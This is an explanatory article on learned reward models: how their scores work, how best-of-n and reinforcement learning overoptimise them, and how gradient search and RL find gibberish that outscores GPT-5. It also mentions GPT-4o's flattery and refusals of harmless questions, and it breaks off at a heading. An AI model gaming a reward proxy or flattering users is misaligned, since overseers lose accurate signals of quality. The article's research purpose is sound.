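# What the highest-scoring outputs of learned reward models look like

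## What does a reward model measure, and how are its highest scores reached?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, higher for responses that people are likely to prefer. Developers use it mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which turns a language model that can only continue text into an assistant that answers questions. People cannot grade every response in a training run, so the reward model grades them instead. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective, a stand-in for what the developers want. The language model being trained is called the policy.

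Developers also use reward models to choose between several finished responses and to filter training data. All of these uses favour high scores, so their results depend a good deal on the highest-scoring outputs that a given search can reach.

### From choices to a number

To create training data for a reward model, an annotator, human or AI, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, part of a course that accompanies the textbook, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred response explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other offers "the atmosphere and stuff". Training has to build a scale from many such choices because the annotator doesn't grade the responses.

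The network itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer. That layer takes the model's internal state at the last token (a token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, a word or a piece of one) and turns it into a single number, r. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 then links the numbers to the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

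This is the logistic function of the score difference. If A scores 2 points more than B, exp(−2) is about 0.135, and the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is 1/1.135, or 88%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%. The formula can also be used to calculate the score gap from the preference rate. If three in four annotators prefer A, the corresponding gap is ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

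The network's training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Once the order is right, the pressure to widen the gap fades quickly, to 12% of its maximum at a gap of 2 and under 1% at a gap of 5. Comparisons therefore determine which of two responses should score higher much better than they determine the size of a large gap. The formula also puts no upper limit on the score.

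A reward model's score predicts which response annotators would choose. Their choices are noisy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. Annotators can also lean consistently towards certain features, such as familiar formats or concise answers. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) works out when a single score per response can reproduce a set of preferences. It cannot if the preferences run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. A consistent leaning forms no circle, so a reward model can fit the data perfectly and still treat the features annotators lean towards as quality.

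### What a raw score means

The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every response to one prompt changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. It shows that equivalent functions imply the same preferences and the same best policy under the usual form of reinforcement learning.

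A score of 7.3 means little unless it is compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. The zero point also differs between reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten open reward models to score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The average score was −30.4 on one model and +16.6 on another. On a third model, the best token scored 4.56, well below the second model's average.

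Shifting all of a prompt's scores by the same amount does no harm when the task is to pick the best response to that prompt, but it matters when responses to different prompts are ranked together. Lambert gives a table of scores for five prompts with four responses each. Taking the best response per prompt keeps one response to each, whereas taking the five highest scores overall keeps two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Adding 0.5 to all four of the fifth prompt's scores leaves the preferences unchanged, yet that prompt then fills at least three of the five places.

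In practice, the shift is less arbitrary than the mathematics allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4 and kept the 30% with the highest raw scores across all prompts. They did this with six reward models, and the average rating of the kept responses ranged from 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average for its prompt, estimated from separately generated responses. This didn't change any ranking within a prompt, but the average rating of the kept responses fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Raw scores evidently carry some information for comparing responses across prompts, even though the training formula doesn't require it. Developers could also train for this directly, since *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward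 Modeling* (2024) points out that nothing in the theory restricts comparisons to responses to the same prompt.

### Classifiers and judges

Several other learned systems grade text, and their top scores mean different things. A classifier learns from single responses labeled, for example, correct or incorrect, and returns a probability. (Researchers working on mathematical reasoning often call such a classifier an outcome reward model.) A score of 0.9 from a well-calibrated classifier is meaningful by itself, because about nine in ten responses with that score are correct. A reward model's score can't be interpreted this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that uses that need real confidence, such as safety filters, require an extra calibration step to convert the score into a probability.

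A judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. One influential prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the model to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and other qualities, ignore their length and order, and then choose one or declare a tie. A judge can also rate responses on a fixed scale, commonly from 0 to 1 or in whole numbers. Many quite different responses can then share the maximum rating, while a reward model can nearly always rank one above another.

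Some judges are also given a reference answer. PSRL's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, part of the documentation of a reinforcement-learning library, lists a reference answer and a rubric among the things a judge may read alongside the response. With a reference, the judge's task is closer to checking whether the response agrees with a known answer than to deciding whether it is good. The score then depends less on taste, though the judge can still get the comparison wrong.

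### Four ways to reach the top end

The simplest method, **best-of-n**, draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far this moves the outputs from the original ones. It is the average, over the selected outputs, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely selection made each one. It is measured in nats, and zero means no change.

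For best-of-n the sum is short. Rank all possible responses by score and give each a percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands at percentile u with density n·u^(n−1), so selection makes a response there n·u^(n−1) times likelier than before. The average logarithm of that factor comes to

KL = ln n − (n−1)/n

With n = 100, the KL divergence is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. It grows slowly beyond that, and each further increase takes much more compute. Coste and colleagues went to n = 12,500, about 8.4 nats, and needed roughly 700 GPU-hours to generate and score the responses for 1,000 prompts. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) went to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The factor n·u^(n−1) never exceeds n, so best-of-100 can make no response more than 100 times as likely as it was before.

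The formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Taking the best of a hundred draws makes the good output almost certain, but this only doubles its probability, so the true divergence is ln 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula gives 3.6. The formula is close to the true value when the n draws are unlikely to include the same output twice, which is usually the case for long responses but less often for one-word answers.

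**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty** changes the policy itself. Training raises the average score minus β times the KL divergence from the original policy. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 7.4 when β = 1 and about 485 million when β = 0.1.

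Reinforcement learning has no cap like the n in best-of-n, and the policy can drift step by step into text it would almost never have written before training. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable amount of optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare the two methods. Past some point, further training against a fixed reward model tends to lower true quality (what the score is supposed to track) while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this stage overoptimisation.

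**Gradient-guided token search** needs no policy. It starts from a string such as "x x x", uses the reward model's gradients to find token swaps that are likely to raise the score, tries them, and repeats. Christian and colleagues adapted an algorithm that other researchers had built to find strings that break chatbots' safety training. Since no language model proposes the text, the result need not resemble anything a person would write.

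**Trying every option.** If outputs are very short, a researcher can score all of them. Christian and colleagues did this for single tokens, scoring about 256,000 for reward models built on Google's Gemma and about 128,000 for those built on Meta's Llama 3. Only this one of the four methods is certain to find the maximum, but it quickly becomes impractical as outputs get longer. The Gemma vocabulary allows about 17 quadrillion three-token strings.

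### The top depends on the search

The highest-scoring output therefore depends on which answers are permitted. For the question about the greatest thing ever, Christian and colleagues found that the best single token on one small reward model was "LOVE", at 4.56. When they let a gradient-guided search use two or three tokens, the top score for the same model and question doubled to about 9.4, with "LIFE" preceded by two asterisks.

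The highest score found depends as much on the search method as on the set of outputs searched. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports that one widely used reward model gives random gibberish an average score of −3.42 and answers by GPT-5 an average of +17.48, but gives gibberish found by reinforcement learning an average of +43.78. A researcher who tested only random strings would have concluded that this model reliably rejects nonsense. Claims about a reward model's highest scores therefore always depend on the search used to find them, and a weak search that finds only sensible answers is weak evidence that nothing stranger scores higher.

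### When the reason for the score changes

The general concern is Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote in its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Under Goodhart's law, a policy may still earn high scores on new prompts because the measure itself is flawed.

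A reward model can fail as a measure when a high score comes from a different feature than the one that earns high scores among ordinary outputs. Suppose a reward model gives one point for each correct fact, up to five, and one point for every 200 words. Ordinary answers run from 100 to 300 words, so length changes their scores by at most one point, while facts change them by up to five. The ordinary answers that score high do so mainly because they are informative. If a search then produces answers of 4,000 words, length alone earns each one 20 points, and an answer of pure padding scores about three times as high as the best ordinary answer. The scoring rule hasn't changed, but the highest scores now depend mainly on length instead of facts.

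Gao and colleagues describe a real example involving answer length. If longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model learns to score longer answers higher without limit. They report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

A score can be extreme without such a change. The best of 100 ordinary answers from the invented example would most likely contain four or five facts and score highest for the usual reason. Some undeserved high scores also have no new mechanism behind them, because a scorer makes random errors and selecting the top scores favours answers whose scores those errors raised. How much luck contributes to the top scores depends on whether the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than they would be if their frequency fell exponentially with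 size.

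## What does text look like after too much training against a reward model?

In 2020, OpenAI researchers trained language models to summarise Reddit posts and optimised some of them well past the point where the summaries stopped improving. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows eight summaries from one such policy next to human-written ones. All eight follow the same template. Each opens with a person doing something annoying, "stubbornly" in six cases, followed by a phrase beginning "despite" and then three question marks. Next come the words "negatively effecting", a misspelled "thoght wise" and a complaint containing a swear word. Every summary contains "pls", and five contain "pls halp".

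The rough gist of each post survives, as Stiennon and colleagues point out, but the template distorts the details. One man wanted to take up gymnastics at 28, and his summary describes him as stubbornly putting it off. In the human-written summary of another post, a girlfriend is secretive on social networks, but in the policy's version she snoops through someone's things. OpenAI's web page about the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, includes a much more ordinary machine summary of the gymnastics post, which is just the question of whether it is too late for him to start.

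### How the ratings rose and fell

The reward model behind these summaries had 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers trained several policies against it with different KL penalties, then asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but as optimisation increased further, annotators liked them less, although the reward model predicted they would like them more. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with people's preferences.

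The eight printed summaries came from a policy with a divergence of about 250 nats from the original one. The study's two final policies, whose summaries annotators preferred to human-written ones, had divergences of only 14 and 18 nats. For a summary of about 50 tokens, 250 nats is 5 nats per token, which corresponds to making each token about 150 times likelier than before. Best-of-n could not come close to this divergence, since by the usual formula it would take about 10^109 draws.

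OpenAI also reports that the best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. So in this experiment, predicted reward was a useful guide to quality up to about the top of the human range, but a bad one some way beyond it.

It is harder to establish why this template scored so well, because the samples alone don't show which phrases raised the score. Some of it looks like an exaggerated version of the training data. About two thirds of the posts concerned relationships, and a good summary of such a post covers who is behaving badly, what harm this does, what the writer has tried and what help the writer wants. The overoptimised summaries include all of this whether or not the post does. The misspellings and triple question marks have no such obvious explanation.

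Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n to optimise ROUGE, a formula that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Quality eventually fell, as it had with the learned reward models, but it peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

### Why every story ended at a wedding

OpenAI researchers also rewarded a GPT model for writing text with positive sentiment, as measured by a learned classifier, and accidentally trained it for too long. Its stories all ended up at a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

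This probably happened because the classifier judged sentiment poorly and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. The reward depended on how positive the text was, not on whether it suited the prompt, so the same ending scored highest for every prompt. A reward for answering the user's request would have favoured different text for different prompts. The summarisation reward model took the post as input along with the summary, which may be why its overoptimised summaries stayed on topic while their style converged.

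A small advantage in reward can cause such a collapse. Suppose the original model ends one story in a thousand with a wedding, and a wedding scores 1 point more than any other ending. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of a wedding by exp(1/β). With β = 1, weddings are still under 0.3% of endings. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 22,000, and weddings make up 96% of endings.

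A reward model scores each response separately, so the thousandth response about a wedding scores as well as the first. The KL penalty is the only part of the objective that favours variety, and only to the extent that the original model's writing was varied.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing a whole curve for many reward models takes a large number of human ratings, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and defined its score as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trained smaller reward models on 90% of these labels. These smaller models, called proxies, had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised GPT-3 policies against the proxies and recorded how the gold score changed.

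The gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas describe the gain over the original policy, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

Best-of-n: gain = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the best-of-n formula has α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, with the gain measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The gain peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero, at d = α/(2β) = 1.5. The divergence there is 2.25 nats, which corresponds to roughly the best of 25 draws. The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β = 3, or about 22,000 draws, and selecting from more responses than that gives worse results than taking the first one.

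| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.176 |
| 25 | 2.26 | 1.50 | 0.225 |
| 400 | 4.99 | 2.23 | 0.171 |
| 22,000 | 9.00 | 3.00 | 0.000 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | −0.051 |

In this example, most of the benefit comes from the first four draws. The decline is slow when measured in draws, since going from 25 to 400 removes only about a quarter of the gain.

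With the same two numbers, the reinforcement learning formula peaks at d = 7.4, about 55 nats, and returns to zero at d = 20, about 400 nats. The two curves can be compared in shape but not in height, because α and β take different values for each method. Whatever those values are, the best-of-n gain falls to zero at twice its peak distance. The reinforcement learning gain is still 61% of its maximum at twice its own peak distance, and it reaches zero at 2.7 times that peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues doubt that it holds near the start of training.

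They found both formulas by trying different shapes rather than deriving them from a theory. However, they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

If the proxy's only fault were independent, normally distributed errors, the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but would keep rising. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline, and the β term, to responses becoming less like those the proxy was trained on, which makes its score track the gold score less closely. They do not rule out heavy-tailed errors, which could also make the gold score fall.

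### What moves the peak

Larger reward models and more training data both reduce overoptimisation. With the policy and the data held fixed, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score dropped. More comparisons also reduced overoptimisation and raised gold scores, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same data four times did not change the gold score, whereas four times as much new data improved it substantially.

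Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their highest gold score at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same for both.

The evidence on the KL penalty is less settled. Lambert writes that a higher penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given KL distance. But in Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance without measurably improving the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. A penalty that only stops training early is still useful if someone knows where to stop.

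Periodically training a new reward model on fresh comparisons looks more promising. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, the formula predicts an additional gain of βd log k. In the invented example, four stages would add about 1.0 to the gain of 0.74 at the original peak. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same across stages and that distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it.

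### When the gold model is wrong

The highest-scoring responses in these best-of-n experiments look very different from the "pls halp" summaries. Gao and colleagues give the responses that a proxy with 12 million parameters scored highest for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10, the winner was "A sponge", which is correct. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it was a sentence about a tornado full of debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy, compared with 0.23 for the sponge. At n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes. Both sentences are fluent, and a reader who didn't know the riddle might not notice anything wrong with their style.

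The gold model gave the tornado a low score, −0.34, but it gave the pothole 0.55, slightly more than the 0.48 it gave the sponge. The gold model is also a reward model and makes errors of its own. The experiment measures only how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it misses any difference between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and add that annotators' choices can differ from what they intend.

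A policy can exploit that last gap with text that looks normal. Lambert's example is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the model told a user who felt like both "god" and a "prophet" that this was "incredibly powerful". Preference data that gives too much weight to being supportive can reinforce such flattery, and a gold model trained on the same kind of data might well score it highly.

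Some bad habits of chatbots have causes other than overoptimisation. In 2023, several chat models refused to answer harmless questions, such as how to kill a process on Linux, and critics blamed "too much RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Lambert considers this inaccurate, because the developers' guidelines for the training data also determined how cautious the models became.

Researchers can detect overoptimisation without a gold model by splitting the human data. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained one reward model on each half of a preference dataset and optimised a policy against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. This method catches errors peculiar to one half of the data, but if annotators consistently prefer flattery, it will miss that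 bias because both reward models will learn to reward it.

### Do the old measurements still hold?

All of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends them to methods that train a policy on preference data without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality, the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Quality evidently still rises and then falls without an explicit reward model.

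Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the closest recent repeat of the gold-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, had between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses, enough for best-of-n up to about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

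This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, while the plain logarithm explained 99.0% and a straight line 57.1%. The returns to data therefore diminish quickly. On the fitted curve, going from 600 comparisons to about 10,000 raises the peak as much as going from 10,000 to 300,000.

Aouad and colleagues also offer a reason. In a simplified model where true quality follows a bell curve, they prove that no method can gain more than

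σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality, K the KL divergence allowed, M the number of comparisons and p the fraction of all responses that are candidates for a given prompt. The K term reproduces the square-root rise that Gao and colleagues observed. The other term reflects how little the data covers. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, only a fraction p of these suit the prompt, and the data contains no information about the rest.

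The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so beyond a certain divergence only more data can raise the limit. If the fraction p of responses that suit a given prompt is one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons support a KL divergence of about 6.4 nats, the same as picking the best of roughly 1,600 samples. That figure depends heavily on p, which is hard to measure, so the formula is more useful for showing how the KL budget should grow with the data than for calculating the budget itself.

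Two of the older findings therefore hold on current models. True quality still rises at first with the square root of the KL divergence, and more preference data still raises the peak. The peak followed nearly the same curve even when the researchers added noise by drawing labels at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, which changed about a third of them.

The decline after the peak is less certain. The new analysis covers the height of the peak, not how steeply quality falls afterwards, and its theorem limits the gain but does not predict a fall. It also does not test its law with human preferences or actual policy training. Its substitute for reinforcement learning takes 8,192 responses that have already been generated and gives more weight to those that score better. Like best-of-n, this method can only select text that an ordinary language model has written, so it could not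 have found anything like the 2020 summaries.

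## What scores highest when the search is not limited to sensible text?

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both normally start with a model that writes fluent prose. Without this starting point, a search can consider code fragments, control tokens and mixtures of several languages. The highest-scoring output then depends a good deal on how long the answer may be.

### The best one-word answers

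The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues scored token by token came from the leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. They had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and used Gemma 2 or a version of Llama 3 as their base model. The vocabularies of these base models contain words and parts of words in many languages, emojis, pieces of computer code, runs of spaces and control tokens, such as the one that marks the end of a text. Few of these tokens are sensible answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is.

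A form of "love" scored highest on eight of the ten models, "LIFE" on one and "freedom" on another. The table lists the top six distinct entries for five of the models, counting different spellings of a word as one entry.

| Base model and size | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | love, life, joy, connection, bliss, peace |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | life, love, disputed, opinion, imagination, inspiration |
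| Gemma 2, 2 billion | love, felicity, sonder, wonder, hope, bliss |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | freedom, love, life, ".life", connection, imagination |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | love, the end-of-text token, subjective, life, exists, ".Nullable" |

"Sonder" is a real but obscure word that the writer John Koenig coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. "Disputed" and "opinion" are reasonable comments on the question, but they don't answer it.

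The last row contains the clearest failures. That model gave its second-highest score to a control token with no meaning, and its top 20 also includes the programming names ".fromLTRB" and "InterruptedException". The 3-billion-parameter model in the row above comes from the same developer, but code fragments fill most of the bottom of its ranking.

Most tokens score badly, but on the smallest model "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the average token. The scores depend on the question. When Christian and colleagues asked for the worst thing ever, words with negative meanings scored higher than they had before. A few tokens, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both questions, so an evasive word can apparently get a good score almost regardless of what the user asked.

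These rankings don't predict what a trained chatbot would write. For the same question, the Gemma language models' most likely first tokens included "The" and "A". For some versions without chat training, they also included "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate". None of those three appears near the top of the reward models' rankings.

### How people rank the same things

Christian and colleagues compared the scores with human opinion using EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two subjects from Wikipedia and asks which they rank higher. About 12,500 people had made 1.8 million of these choices among about 7,500 people, things and concepts. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a reworded question: "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?"

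"Unconditional love" scored highest on five models, and "Compassion" and "Imagination" each scored highest on one. On two other models, the top scorers were "Sports bra" and "Gödel, Escher, Bach", the title of a book about minds and formal systems. The "Sports bra" model is the one that ranked the end-of-text token second. The other model's best single tokens were forms of "love", "happiness", "life" and "possibility", so a sensible winner on one set of candidates doesn't guarantee a sensible winner on another.

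Kendall's τ measures how similar two complete rankings are. It is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. The average τ was 0.55 between two reward models, or agreement on about 78% of pairs, and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's visitors, or agreement on about 65% of pairs. Individual models' τ with the visitors ranged from 0.22 to 0.39.

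Agreement was lower at both ends of the human ranking, with a τ of 0.19 among the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Some drop is unavoidable because items of similar rank are harder to put in order, but that doesn't explain why agreement was lower at the bottom than at the top. People ranked "The Holocaust" last, and most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

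The reward models favoured feelings and ideals. People ranked "Universe" first and "Gravity" seventh, but both had an average rank of about 320 on the models. People ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while its average rank on the models was 5,913.

The human ranking is a rough standard because the visitors are not a representative sample, they see pictures, and they answer a looser question ("Which do you rank higher?") than the models did. The τ of 0.29 therefore reflects both model errors and differences between the two tasks. The agreement of 0.55 between models is not affected by task differences, because all ten scored the same items for the same question. Developers who swap one highly ranked reward model for another can expect a different order for more than a fifth of pairs of these items.

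### Common words and names of groups

Christian and colleagues found that more frequent English words scored significantly higher on all ten reward models when the question was about the best thing ever, on eight when it was about the greatest, and on seven when it was about the worst. How common a word is should not matter to a model that is supposed to measure quality.

Positive words are also more common than negative ones, which could produce this result without any bias towards common words. When Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word is, the effect remained significant on only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but on eight for "worst". The evidence for a separate frequency bias is fairly weak for the positive questions and stronger for the negative one. They suspect this bias comes from the underlying language models, which learned to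 expect common words during pretraining.

The results for words describing groups of people are more troubling. On the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing ever. The website's visitors ranked "Black people" about 200th, but its average rank on the reward models was 6,591.

A middling score would mean little, since few people would name any group as the greatest thing ever, but these scores are close to those of slurs and words for violent crime. A simple judgement that the groups are bad doesn't seem to explain them, because it should raise the score when the question asks for the worst thing. But in a search for the lowest-scoring short answers on the smallest model, the token "Jews" turned up for both "greatest" and "worst". Christian and colleagues think the probable cause is the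 training data, in which these words occur disproportionately in unsafe or rejected responses. A model trained on such data can learn to lower the score whenever one of these words appears, whatever the sentence means.

### Why some models favour love and others freedom

Researchers can trace some of the differences between sensible winners to the base model. In the first study, the choice of Gemma or Llama accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how differently two reward models ranked tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with the same ten reward models and 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good and half for something bad.

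Psychologists have compiled a dictionary of words for two broad kinds of value, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals and achievement, with words such as "freedom" and "success", while communion covers relationships, with words such as "love" and "family". For positive questions, the ten highest-scoring tokens on the Gemma-based models included an average of five of the dictionary's communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For negative questions, the difference reversed.

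The language models from which the reward models were made show the same difference, even before any chat training. To measure it, the researchers turned round the formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which exp(r/β) multiplies each original probability. Given the probabilities before and after, the reward must be

r = β · ln(probability after / probability before) + a constant

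The constant depends only on the prompt. This works for any two language models, even if neither was derived from the other, so one can calculate which reward would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw calculation gives its highest scores to tokens that neither model would ever write. In an invented example, "Freedom" has a probability of 0.1 in Gemma and 0.4 in Llama, while a meaningless fragment has probabilities of 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹². The logarithm of the ratio is 1.4 for "Freedom" and 6.9 for the fragment. Christian and colleagues fixed this by multiplying each logarithm by the token's average probability in the two models, which gives "Freedom" a score of 0.35 and the fragment a score of almost zero.

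With this correction, "Freedom" had the highest reward for turning a small Gemma into a small Llama, out of about 85,500 tokens the two models share. A pair of asterisks used for formatting had the lowest reward, and "Love" had the second-lowest. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

Preference data reduces the gap but doesn't always remove it. The researchers trained reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed, and then stayed roughly constant from about a third of the way through training. They estimate that mitigating it takes around 100,000 comparisons or more. Some published reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, but their training method is designed to preserve part of the base model's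 language ability, which may be why the gap persisted.

Even when the highest-scoring word is apt, it can reveal less about the annotators than about which company's language model the developer started from.

### Longer answers by gradient search

To search for longer answers, Christian and colleagues (2025) dropped "in one word" from the question and used gradient-guided token search on the smallest of the ten models.

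The highest-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?", at 9.68, contains "authentic Love" and ends "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" A search that started from a sensible statement that the question is subjective ended with "congratulations ENJOY dearly bespoke bliss" and a score of 9.34. One of the highest-scoring answers about the worst thing ever includes "This famous response WINS!" Many of the high-scoring strings are ungrammatical, and emojis are common.

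The highest-scoring long strings are still related enough to the question that a reader could guess roughly what the user had asked. Much like the highest-scoring single tokens, their words are about love, beauty, bliss and differences of opinion. The lowest-scoring long strings consist mainly of code fragments.

The extra length also raised the score very little. The best three-token answer in the earlier search had scored about 9.4, though for a slightly different question. There may be no answers at these lengths that score much higher, or the search may have got stuck, since it changes only a few tokens at a time and can stop at a string that no small change improves. Results for one small model cannot show which explanation is right.

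### Gibberish that scores higher than GPT-5

A stronger search on a larger model produced much stranger results. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* targeted an 8-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 and ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the reward model's score alone, with no KL penalty.

An ordinary policy would have started with fluent answers and might never have produced anything else, so the researchers scrambled everything the policy wrote before the reward model scored it. Language models store each token as a number. In one version of the experiment, the policy used the numbering of Alibaba's Qwen3, while the reward model read the same numbers using Llama's. In the other, a fixed random shuffle replaced each ordinary token with another from the same vocabulary. In both versions,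 a fluent answer reached the reward model as nonsense, and training could only change which nonsense the reward model received.

The researchers then scored eight answers to each of 100 new prompts and repeated the whole experiment on a second reward model, built on Qwen3. These are the average scores:

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
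| Answers by GPT-5 | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Optimised gibberish, different numbering | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| Optimised gibberish, shuffled vocabulary | +43.78 | +14.81 |

On the Llama-based model, all 800 answers from the shuffled version scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, as did 97.6% of those from the other version, so the averages don't depend on a few outliers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 26.3 points means that annotators would choose the GPT-5 answer over the gibberish about once in 260 billion comparisons. The size of such a large gap is unreliable anyway, but here the model also ranks the two answers in the wrong order.

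The strings do not resemble answers. One prompt asked for the worst thing about being a graduate student. The response mixed Czech and Vietnamese fragments with many repetitions of a reserved control token and scored 36.50, while GPT-5's response scored 28.75. Another prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" and scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

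The attack also worked on the Qwen-based model, but less strongly. About 98% of the answers from one version and 93% from the other scored above GPT-5's. Raw scores are not comparable between reward models, but the gap between the scores of random tokens and GPT-5's answers gives a rough unit for each. The best gibberish beat GPT-5 by 1.26 times that gap on the Llama-based model and by 0.54 times on the Qwen-based model. The shuffled version scored higher than the other version on the Llama-based model and lower on the Qwen-based model, so neither way of scrambling is generally stronger.

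### The jump after 1,792 tokens

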